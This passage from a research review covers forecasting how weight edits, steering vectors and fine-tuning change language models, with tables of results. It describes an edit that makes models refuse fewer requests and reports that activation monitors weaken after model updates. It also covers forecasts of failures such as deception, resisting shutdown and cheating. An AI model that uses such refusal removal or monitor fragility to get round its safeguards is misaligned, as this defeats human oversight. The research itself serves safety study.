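A developer can therefore compute W′ = W − a ddᵀW once and save it in place of W. This has the same effect as intervening on this component in every forward pass, without extra computation. Setting a = 1 ablates the direction, a smaller value only weakens it, and changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies it.

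If a component writes (2, 1) and the direction d is (0.6, 0.8), the component's output contains 2 units of d. With a = 0.5, the edit removes one unit and leaves (1.4, 0.2), while amplification adds one unit and gives (2.6, 1.8). If the component writes (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of d, neither edit changes anything. Amplification can therefore strengthen only what the model already writes. Steering with a constant vector doesn't have this limit, but it needs a bias term, which many models lack.

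### What later training did to two edits

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote edits into five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights further. Glass and colleagues first presented the experiments at a 2026 workshop, under the title *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*

One edit amplified a direction for brevity, found by comparing activations on prompts with and without a request for a very brief answer. Amplifying it at full strength in every layer produced broken text, so the strength was tuned layer by layer to shorten answers with little effect on unrelated prompts. The other edit made the models refuse fewer requests.

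The later training was not designed to attack either edit. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. For reinforcement learning, the models answered prompts from a public dataset of human preferences, and a reward model scored the answers. Glass and colleagues measured how much of each edit's effect remained:

preservation = (original − later) / (original − edited).

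For example, Llama-3-8B's brief answers averaged 129.6 tokens originally, 76.0 after the edit and 75.1 after reinforcement learning. Preservation is therefore (129.6 − 75.1) / (129.6 − 76.0), or 102%. A score of 0% means the behaviour returned to its original level.

| Model | Brevity, after SFT | Brevity, after RL | Refusal, after SFT | Refusal, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 95% | 38% | 100% |
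| Llama-3.1-8B | 118% | 109% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 122% | 102% | 56% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 113% | 15% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −3% | 96% | −4% | 89% |
| Mean | 73% | 103% | 31% | 98% |

The brevity and refusal edits both survived reinforcement learning. Under supervised fine-tuning, the brevity edit lasted in the three Llama models, while the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect on average.

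Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the later training opposed each behaviour. They estimate that only about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples, or around 260, contain refusals, but supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of those responses. Few examples contradict brevity. In reinforcement learning, the reward model gave harmful answers low scores, but the model had no written refusals to imitate. A model that has almost stopped refusing also rarely produces a refusal for the reward to reinforce, so the pressure to refuse was probably weak.

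This account is plausible, but Glass and colleagues didn't test it by varying the number of opposing examples. The two edits also differ in kind, since one amplifies a direction and the other removes or weakens one. The reinforcement learning used a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps, which could explain much of why its effect was milder. Glass and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comparison of training methods.

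SOLAR doesn't fit the account well, because it lost all of its brevity after training on data that rarely favored longer answers. Qwen's low score is less of a problem because its answers were already so short that the edit removed only 13.7 tokens, and supervised fine-tuning added back about ten.

### Subtracting what training does to an unedited model

Preservation compares the final model with the original one, so it credits the edit with anything later training would have done anyway. Glass and colleagues checked for this by also running reinforcement learning on the unedited models, whose brief answers shrank from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average. The edited models ended at 59.4. The edit was therefore still responsible for a difference of

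95.9 − 59.4 = 36.5 tokens,

compared with 47.1 before the later training. By this measure 77% of its effect remained, rather than 103%. They don't report the same control for brevity under supervised fine-tuning, so the scores of 118% and 122% may include some shortening that had nothing to do with the edit.

An apparent relapse can also disappear when compared with the control. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to stop following cues in their prompts, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instruction data. The Gemma models seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of the improvement, depending on the training method. But the original model also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning. With that increase subtracted, none of the Gemma losses was distinguishable from random variation between runs.

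### The edit stays while the behaviour returns

One might expect a behaviour to return because training restores the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly a matrix writes along d, which is the length of the vector dᵀW, and computing the share of the removed (or added) strength that later training reversed:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_later‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

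As a made-up example, if an edit cuts the strength from 10 to 2 and later training raises it to 2.08, then ρ = 0.08 / 8 = 1%. The average ρ for the refusal edit was also about 1% after supervised fine-tuning, the condition in which the edit lost 69% of its effect. No run had a ρ above 2%. Across all 20 runs, the correlation between ρ and the return of the behaviour was 0.23, which could easily be due to chance.

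Later training changed the weights along d nearly three times as much as along a random direction. But the vector dᵀW determines which inputs make the component write along d, and the changes to it had little in common with the original pattern (a cosine similarity of 0.071 in the runs where Glass and colleagues could compare the two). They conclude that the behaviour returned by a new route rather than through a reversal of the edit. They didn't trace that route, and they measured only two kinds of matrix, so they have more evidence against a reversal than for any particular alternative.

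Similarly, model editing can work at layers where causal tracing shows no effect, because a change in one place can override what another place contributes. This also means that a developer has to test the behaviour again to check whether a fix has survived, since looking for the fix in the weights can't show this.

Before further training, a developer could forecast whether a change will survive by estimating how the new data would push the model. Grant and colleagues' gradient measurement estimates this push along a single direction without updating any weights. Glass and colleagues didn't try it. The measurement might also fail to detect the problem here, because a model that works around an edit may use directions other than d.

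### Changes that training put there

A fine-tuned behaviour may be more or less durable than an edit with the same immediate effect. Glass and colleagues didn't compare their brevity edit with a model fine-tuned to be brief, so their results don't show which lasts longer. Other work suggests that how a behaviour was introduced affects how long it lasts.

In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), models kept about 80% of their original knowledge through later fine-tuning, but were worse at retaining facts inserted by editing. ROME edits were especially fragile when the fine-tuning data had a different format from the edited facts. Testing an edit just after making it wouldn't reveal this weakness.

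For broader behaviours, training at an earlier stage or on a larger scale seems to help. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. One had learned the target behaviour from fine-tuning alone, and the other had received an extra stage of training on a document describing the intended behaviour before the same kind of fine-tuning. The version with the extra stage held on to the behaviour better under later harmless training, though this was a single run. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that the effects of pretraining data on alignment survived both post-training and later harmless fine-tuning. ("Post-training" covers everything that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant.)

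*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) used a harsher test, fine-tuning on harmful data. After this fine-tuning, a model that had been trained by reinforcement learning to have beneficial traits scored 0.08 lower on one measure of misalignment, while the version without that training scored 0.36 lower.

### Directions that survive from pretraining

A diagnostic may also stop being valid as the model changes. If a direction measured at one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) still steers a later checkpoint, a developer may be able to reuse it instead of measuring a new one.

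Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this with 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They looked for directions for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, they had the models continue texts about a character called Alex, described as having either the trait or its opposite. They then filtered the continuations with a judge and computed the directions much as in the recipe for preventative steering.

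The length of a typical activation changes a lot during pretraining, so adding the same vector at the same strength could be a large push at one checkpoint and a small one at another. They therefore set the push as a fraction c of the average activation length μ in the model they were steering:

h′ = h + cμ v/‖v‖.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion of six trillion tokens. Humour took much longer than evil to become steerable. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) also found that different concepts become steerable at different times.

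In the finished base model, the evil vector raised the judge's evil score (out of 100) by 11.2 points, from a baseline of 1.5, on prompts like those used to find it, and by 21.5 points on dialogues. The largest effect reported in the control experiments was 42.5 points, for sycophancy. Across the checkpoints tested, real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of random vectors of the same length or vectors computed from shuffled labels.

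The directions changed a good deal during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Early vectors still steered the finished base model and its post-trained versions. This may be partly because adding a vector with a similarity of 0.3, scaled to half the activation's length, moves the activation by 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of its length along the final direction.

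Later vectors generally worked better on the post-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of steering on impoliteness and strengthened it on the other three traits. DPO then weakened the effects for evil and sycophancy, and the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

The results on Apertus-8B, a model with different training data, were similar to the OLMo results except for evil, so a developer could not have relied on OLMo to forecast that trait. Vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens, nearly 90% of the way through pretraining, worked in the base model but had almost no effect on evil in the post-trained model.

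Moskvoretskii and colleagues also had to choose a new strength c for the post-trained models. It rose only from 0.5 to 0.55 for evil in OLMo, but in Apertus it rose from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness. The direction therefore carried over better than the strength. Researchers who compare candidates at one fixed strength could reject a direction after post-training only because the strength had become too low.

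### What survives post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. They measured a direction for whether a statement is true, then used it to flip the model's verdict on statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." A score of 1 means a complete flip. When they tested the post-trained Llama on statements about cities, its own direction scored 0.88 and the base model's direction scored 0.90. Across six datasets, the two scores never differed by more than 0.04.

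The refusal direction from the base model mostly failed to transfer. Models learn to refuse during post-training, whereas the ability to tell true statements from false ones largely comes from pretraining. Directions may therefore transfer worst for the behaviours that post-training is meant to change, which matter most to a forecaster. In the persona results, however, DPO reduced the effect of steering OLMo towards evil but did not eliminate it, so this isn't a strict rule.

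Du and colleagues also patched activations between true and false statements at every layer and token position. The resulting maps for Llama's base and post-trained versions had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998. These maps are much coarser than circuits, which specify individual connections, so the high correlations may be compatible with the finding that circuits move during fine-tuning. They also set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which hides changes among weaker positions. Individual positions still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

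Detectors can become less accurate after a model update even when the information they read survives. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes and tested them again after various updates to the models. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, caused a drop that large in only about 2% of cases. Retraining the probes on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there but no longer lay along the direction the original probes had learned.

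Duan also forecast which probes would fail, using only measurements taken before the update. The forecasts had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past results. In three of four tests, the forecasts beat the averages by the margin set in advance. They missed that margin when the predictor was applied to a model not used to fit it, as a developer with a new model would need to do. However, the study included only two models, so the predictor had little to learn from.

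The persona study shows that a direction can survive post-training, but not that steering with it predicts what post-training will do. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed only one post-training recipe per model family, so they didn't compare different recipes on the same base model. They also didn't test whether post-training changed the model's ordinary behaviour by moving its activations along such directions.

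*AntiPaSTO* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison because it measured how easily OLMo-3 could be steered under two training recipes. In the branch trained as an ordinary assistant, the steering score fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 at the end. In the branch trained to reason at length, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2, then rose to 6.4. Both branches started from the same base model, so a steering result from that model would have given the same forecast for both.

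## Checking that an inference-time result means what it seems to

A forecast can go wrong before training starts if the inference-time test gives a misleading picture of the untrained model. Steering may have little effect because the steering vector is a poor one, even though training could change the behaviour easily. It may also have a large effect because it pushes the activations to values that training would never produce. Developers can catch many of these errors with extra tests that need no training run.

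### Sweep the dose

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or speaking as a caring peer. They generated 1.42 million responses using 50 prompts, two kinds of steering vector and up to 45 strengths. A language model labelled each response as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the response no longer answers the prompt coherently).

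As the strength rose, under-steering became rarer and over-steering more common, so the success rate climbed and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, only 11–23% of responses were successful, depending on the model and the kind of vector. The best strength and the width of the useful range differed greatly between concepts. On two of the models, vectors taken from trained classifiers needed coefficients about 20 times larger than vectors made from average differences. On the third, the classifier vectors needed coefficients less than a twentieth as large as on the other two. A screen that tests every candidate at the same coefficient can reject a good vector that needs a different one.

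Developers should report all three outcomes at each strength, because a low rate of the behaviour can come from either kind of failure. In one of Wang and colleagues' Reagan trials, for example, the predicted rate fell to zero because the text became incoherent, not because the dataset suppresses mentions of Reagan.

Steering was least successful for surface features such as emojis and capital letters (7–15%, compared with 13–30% for discourse-level behaviours such as asking a clarifying question). Fine-tuning can teach these features very well, as it did with capital letters in Grant and colleagues' experiments, so ranking behaviours by how well steering works would probably underrate how easily a model learns formatting.

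A full sweep of steering strengths takes a lot of compute, so Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first few tokens of a steered response. It compares the activations with and without steering on the same tokens. For vectors made from average differences, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 0.8 across the three outcomes on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. It was most accurate on over-steering and often misclassified success as under-steering. Using it to choose which strengths to try found about 98% as many successes as a full sweep while generating about 11% as many tokens. However, the classifier must be trained on labelled responses.

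### Compare the push with natural differences

A steering strength that gives coherent text may still push activations far outside the model's normal range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the change in activation that occurs naturally when the model switches from one task to another. In the two cases studied, the vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change. Steering at the natural scale had little effect. Replacing the activation at one layer with the one the model computes for the target task had less than 2% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers too.

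A vector that works only at such lengths may be using a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways. The dormant number in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network is one example. Steering in a straight line can also miss the intended behaviour because the activations for related outputs lie along a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that following the curve kept the model's predictions much closer to the target distribution.

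An oversized steering vector is a reason to distrust a forecast of success, since training may never use the same route. Training could still succeed, though, because it can also move activations outside their usual range. It could also succeed when steering at the natural scale has only a weak effect, because training can change many layers at once, and Shih and colleagues got a much larger effect by patching many layers.

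### Look at individual inputs

A positive average can hide inputs on which steering lowers the score of the desired answer. Suppose steering raises that score by 3 on two questions and lowers it by 3 on a third. The average change is +1, the same as for a vector that raises the score by 1 on all three.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-chat. They built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, and all seven kinds worked on average. But steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions (cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86) but performed about equally well, so switching to another kind of prompt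 is unlikely to fix an unreliable vector.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable. The vector's average effect therefore depends on the test set. Suppose its effect is +1 when the correct answer is already more probable and −1 when the wrong answer is. The average is then +0.4 on a test set where the correct answer is already more probable for 70% of inputs, and −0.4 on one where that is true for 30%.

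This matters for forecasting because fine-tuning on correct answers usually changes a model most on the questions it got wrong, which are the ones where such a vector pushes it away from the correct answer. A developer should therefore report the steering effect separately for questions the model already gets right and questions it gets wrong.

Braun and colleagues could partly explain which datasets steer well. Steering was stronger and more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering vector. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the separation between positive and negative activations explained only 0.2% of the variance in steering success across 50 behaviours, which seems to conflict with the result on overlap. But it measured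 the raw size of the difference, and a large difference can still leave a lot of overlap. For example, two groups whose averages are 10 apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 20, while groups whose averages are only 2 apart barely overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.5.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly. Training isn't limited to a single direction, so an unreliable steering vector is weak evidence that training will fail.

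A developer also needs to check that adding a direction strengthens the concept it detects. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. Using one for preventative steering, which has to induce the unwanted trait, could make the trained model worse. Adding and subtracting the direction at inference time, before this training, would reveal the problem.

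### Compare with changes of the same size

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour, so developers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. For example, *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT towards using analogies. Random vectors left the main score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

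Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance. In Gupta and Gupta's experiment, the real vector produced nearly twice the KL divergence of a random one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjust the strength of each vector until they all cause about the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. For small pushes, the divergence is approximately

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv,

where c is the strength, v the vector, and F a matrix describing how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is 4 for the real vector and 1 for a random one, the random vector needs twice the strength for a fair comparison.

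Luo and colleagues tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The vector shifted the score for the desired answer by 4.23 on average. They compared it with three sets of 320 control vectors. The first set contained random vectors, and the second contained random vectors restricted to the eight main directions in which activations vary. For the third, they swapped the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs and rebuilt the vector.

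| Control vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls with cosine similarity to it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random within main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Randomly swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The vector passed the first two comparisons but missed the significance threshold set in advance for the third. That failure is hard to interpret because all four controls that beat it had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with it, making them near-copies. Random vectors are too easy to beat, since in a space with thousands of dimensions their cosine similarity with the real vector is close to zero. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the controls are to the real vector along with the result.

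A vector can also beat random ones because of how the answers are coded. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the average advantage over random vectors was 4.94 standard deviations with the original coding and zero with the coding reversed. Part of the effect probably depended on the coding rather than on what the answers meant. A forecast for open-ended behaviour shouldn't rely on a single answer format.

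Ablations also need a control of equal size. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that zero ablation and mean ablation change the activations by different amounts. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers by replacing one block's output with its average. As a control, they shuffled the numbers in the resulting change, which kept its size but broke its connection with what the block had computed.

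In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and using the shuffled change instead lowered it by almost exactly as much. The ablation scores therefore mostly showed which positions in the network were fragile. In DeiT-Small, removing the real content lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control did, so the test can detect content that matters. A developer who uses ablation to choose which components to train could run this control before comparing the chosen components with random ones in training runs.

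Blocks can matter together even when each has a small effect on its own. Removing all six attention blocks from the MambaVision model lowered its score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. Shuffled changes of the same size to all six blocks lowered the score by at most 7.8 points. A forecaster who added up the single-block results would greatly underestimate the effect of a training run that changed all six.

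### Patch and ablate the same component

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities, even in a model whose components simply add up. Let a be how active a component is and β its effect on the answer per unit of activity. Patching it from a donor prompt into a receiver prompt changes the answer's score by

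β(a_donor − a_receiver),

while ablating it on the receiver prompt changes the score by

−βa_receiver.

Patching depends on the difference between the two prompts, and ablation on the component's level in one of them.

In the proof's example with two components, the model cheats when their total contribution is above zero. Each component contributes 1 on a prompt that asks for cheating and −0.5 on an ordinary prompt.

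| Test on the ordinary prompt | First component | Second component | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Honest |
| Patch the first | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Cheats |
| Patch the second | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Cheats |
| Ablate the first | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Honest |
| Ablate the second | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Honest |

Patching either component makes the model cheat, but ablating either one does not. A developer who used only ablation might conclude that neither component matters. A developer who patched only the first might freeze it to keep the model from learning to cheat, but training could still produce cheating through the second.

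The opposite error is also possible. If a component contributes 3 on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, while ablating it lowers the score by 3. Such a component may be essential for the model to work at all and have nothing to do with the difference between cheating and honesty.

In real models, other components may also react to an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Ablating the main heads that supply "Mary" lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup heads increased their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. An unlearning run that changed only the main heads might fail for the same reason.

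Khemais's formulas leave out these reactions. In tests on small transformers, the formulas were less accurate for ablations that caused larger reactions (rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations). After 14 ablations, a clear cutoff seemed to separate accurate from inaccurate cases, but it disappeared when Khemais tested 25 more, so developers have no safe threshold to use.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends patching in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda do, because a successful patch shows only that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour. Even if all the tests give the same result, training may use components that the untrained model doesn't.

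### Test other behaviours

Steering towards one behaviour usually changes many others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, typically by 0.20–0.25 on a four-point scale, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or terser, explained about 64% of the variance in these effects.

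Developers often look for side effects by computing the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, but this explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects. One reason is that two vectors have a single cosine similarity, while the effect of steering towards one trait on another often differs from the effect in reverse. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector's low similarity to the refusal vector was also no evidence that steering with it would leave refusals unchanged.

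The study's own forecast accounts for how the model transforms the steering vector v. It uses ordinary, unsteered text to fit a matrix W, which predicts later activations from earlier ones, and a probe r for each behaviour. The predicted side effect is the dot product of Wv and r. Suppose v = (1, 0), r = (−1, 1) and Wv = (0.5, 1). Using v without W gives v · r = −1, which predicts that steering suppresses the behaviour. With W, the result is Wv · r = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which predicts an increase.

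This method got the direction right for 68–78% of the side effects in the tenth it predicted to be largest, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was much worse at ranking the effects of a given vector, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39. Two measurements of the same effects on different prompts had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, so measurement noise accounts for little of the error. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected, and some behaviours changed easily whichever vector the researchers used.

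Developers can use these forecasts to decide what else to test in a trained model, but the forecasts can't replace those tests. Steering may damage refusals because of the particular vector used, which would be a poor reason to reject the training method. Training may also cause damage elsewhere even if steering looks harmless.

### Predicting whether steering will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) forecasts how well steering itself will work, without steering the model. Billa scores each layer by the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first, then takes the highest score over all layers. In five models, the rank correlation between this highest score and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concepts with two possible answers each.

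The logit lens works here because steering has to move the activation in a direction that the model's output step converts into the desired token. Being able to read a concept from the activations isn't enough for steering to work. A trained classifier separated the two groups with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect.

As a rule of thumb, Billa advises against steering a concept with a peak score below 0.05 and considers it promising above 0.1. Part of the high correlation comes from easy cases, where both the score and the steering effect are near zero. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the models, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. A developer should also check the token's starting probability, which explains some of the exceptions. Steering towards "she" had almost no effect despite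 a score of 0.50, because the model already gave that token a probability of about 0.4.

The method has been validated mainly on single-token answers, and it needed the concepts to be closely matched. In an earlier comparison of five dissimilar tasks, the correlation was only 0.18. The score was also less reliable for choosing a layer on one of those tasks, geography, where the recommended layer had 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

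These correlations only predict how well steering will work. Billa fine-tuned none of the models, and a low score can have causes that training could remove. On the geography task, the logit lens recovered the correct answer 28% of the time at its best layer, but a small trained network recovered it every time. The model held the information in a form that its output step couldn't use directly, and fine-tuning can change the layers that convert it. Training can also teach a concept that the model doesn't yet represent at all. A high score, meanwhile, doesn't measure whether the training data and reward will push the model towards the concept. Adila and colleagues found that combining weight training with steering outperformed either alone on real datasets, which is further evidence that each can make changes the other can't.

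## Forecasting from data, probes and weaker models without intervening

A developer can try to predict the result of a training run without intervening on the model. They could read the dataset, ask a language model for a prediction, or look at what the same data did to a weaker model. An intervention is worth the extra work only if it predicts better than these methods or improves their predictions when combined with them.

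### A benchmark of 5,000 forecasts

For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on various subsets of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and resisting shutdown. Each combination of model, dataset and failure gives one forecasting question, and their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions.

Ten of the datasets each show one kind of failure in one field, such as sycophantic business advice. The researchers kept only answers that a GPT-5 monitor didn't flag as unsafe, so the flaws aren't obvious. Six datasets contain ordinary questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, with flawed examples making up 0% to 50% of the data.

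To measure a failure, they ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, and count how often it picks the one misaligned answer. To count as emergence, a statistically significant rise must also exceed the limit for harmless drift,

μ + Kσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six ordinary datasets cause in the same model. They set K separately for each model, at the lowest value that lets through no more than 5% of harmless runs. Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 3. The threshold is then 1.7 points, so a rise of 1.2 points doesn't count even if it is statistically significant.

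The threshold can be very low for models that barely change under harmless training. About 15% of the failures that emerged on the other datasets involved a rise of less than one point. Excluding these cases from the test hardly changes the scores below.

### Four signals and a regression

The best forecaster combines four signals, all available before the target model is trained on the new dataset.

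| Signal | How it is measured | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often this failure emerged in earlier training runs on other models and datasets | +0.96 |
| Coherence | How consistently the new dataset pushes towards this failure, as scored by a language model | −0.50 |
| Breadth | The dataset's highest coherence score for any of the 16 failures | +2.40 |
| Starting rate | How often the untrained target model picks the misaligned answers | −0.19 |

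To score coherence, a GPT-5 agent samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on anything in them that might corrupt a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples and gives a score for each failure.

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability. It measures each signal in standard deviations from its average, multiplies it by its weight, adds the results to −1.97 and applies the logistic function. If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. For a dataset one standard deviation above average in both coherence and breadth, the sum is −1.97 − 0.50 + 2.40 = −0.07, which gives 48%. If the failure's base rate is also one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises to 71%.

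Coherence and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects, and the negative weight on coherence doesn't mean that coherent data are safer. The regression does just as well without coherence. Breadth matters because a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several.

### How the forecasters scored

Chen and colleagues tested the forecasters on 426 questions about the five strongest models and nine new datasets.

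| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Regression on the four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Frontier models, given results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 |
| The failure's base rate alone | 0.713 |
| An open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| The target model, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The regression's Brier score was 0.134, better than the 0.17 for a constant forecast of 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression when given the same signals, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than the constant forecast's.

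The base rate alone beat every directly prompted frontier model, but it can't help a developer choose between datasets, because it is the same for all of them. When Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts within each kind of failure, the base rate had an AUROC of 0.500. Adding the starting rate raised the AUROC to 0.700, and adding the two signals from reading the data raised it to 0.792.

The regression is much worse at predicting how different models will respond to the same dataset. The starting rate is its only input that differs between models, and it has little influence on the forecast. In the runs used for fitting, the dataset explained 33% of the variance in whether a failure emerged and the model explained 19%. Another 40% came from particular models responding differently to particular datasets and from noise. An intervention might predict some of that 40%, because its result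 depends on both the model and the data.

The 426 questions are also not fully independent, since they come from 27 fine-tuning runs and six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across 200 random splits of the models and datasets.

### Using results from other models

Chen and colleagues also gave three frontier models a table showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. This raised the frontier models' AUROC from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, so a team might learn a lot from one inexpensive training run. Chen and colleagues don't report adding these results to the regression, but the combination might have done better than either method alone.

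Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular pattern across models. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in other fields. For each pair of fields, the two rates followed roughly the same line in every model:

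z_other = a + b z_trained.

Here z is a rate converted to standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.6 (invented figures). If a model gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, z_trained is 1 and the line predicts a z_other of 0.1, which means unsafe answers to 54% of questions in the other field.

To test the forecast, they fitted the lines on four models and used them to predict the rates in the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy. The sycophancy forecast is less impressive than its R² suggests, because sycophancy was about equally common in all fields, trained or not. Some slopes also differed between models. After training on unsafe sports advice, for example, the slope for medical questions was 0.16 in OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other models.

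The forecast requires the behaviour's rate in the trained field, which a developer can measure only after training. It therefore mainly reduces the amount of testing needed. Before training, a developer could still use the rate they expect to reach to estimate how far the behaviour would spread.

### From forecasts to better-behaved models

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, their system forecasts which failures the dataset will cause, and a classifier given the forecast removes examples that show those failures. It removed 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat. The table shows how much fine-tuning then increased misalignment, in percentage points averaged over 15 failures, after this filtering and after removing 244 random examples instead.

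| Model | All examples | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped every model on the multiple-choice questions, but on GPT-4.1 random removal helped more, and nobody has explained why.

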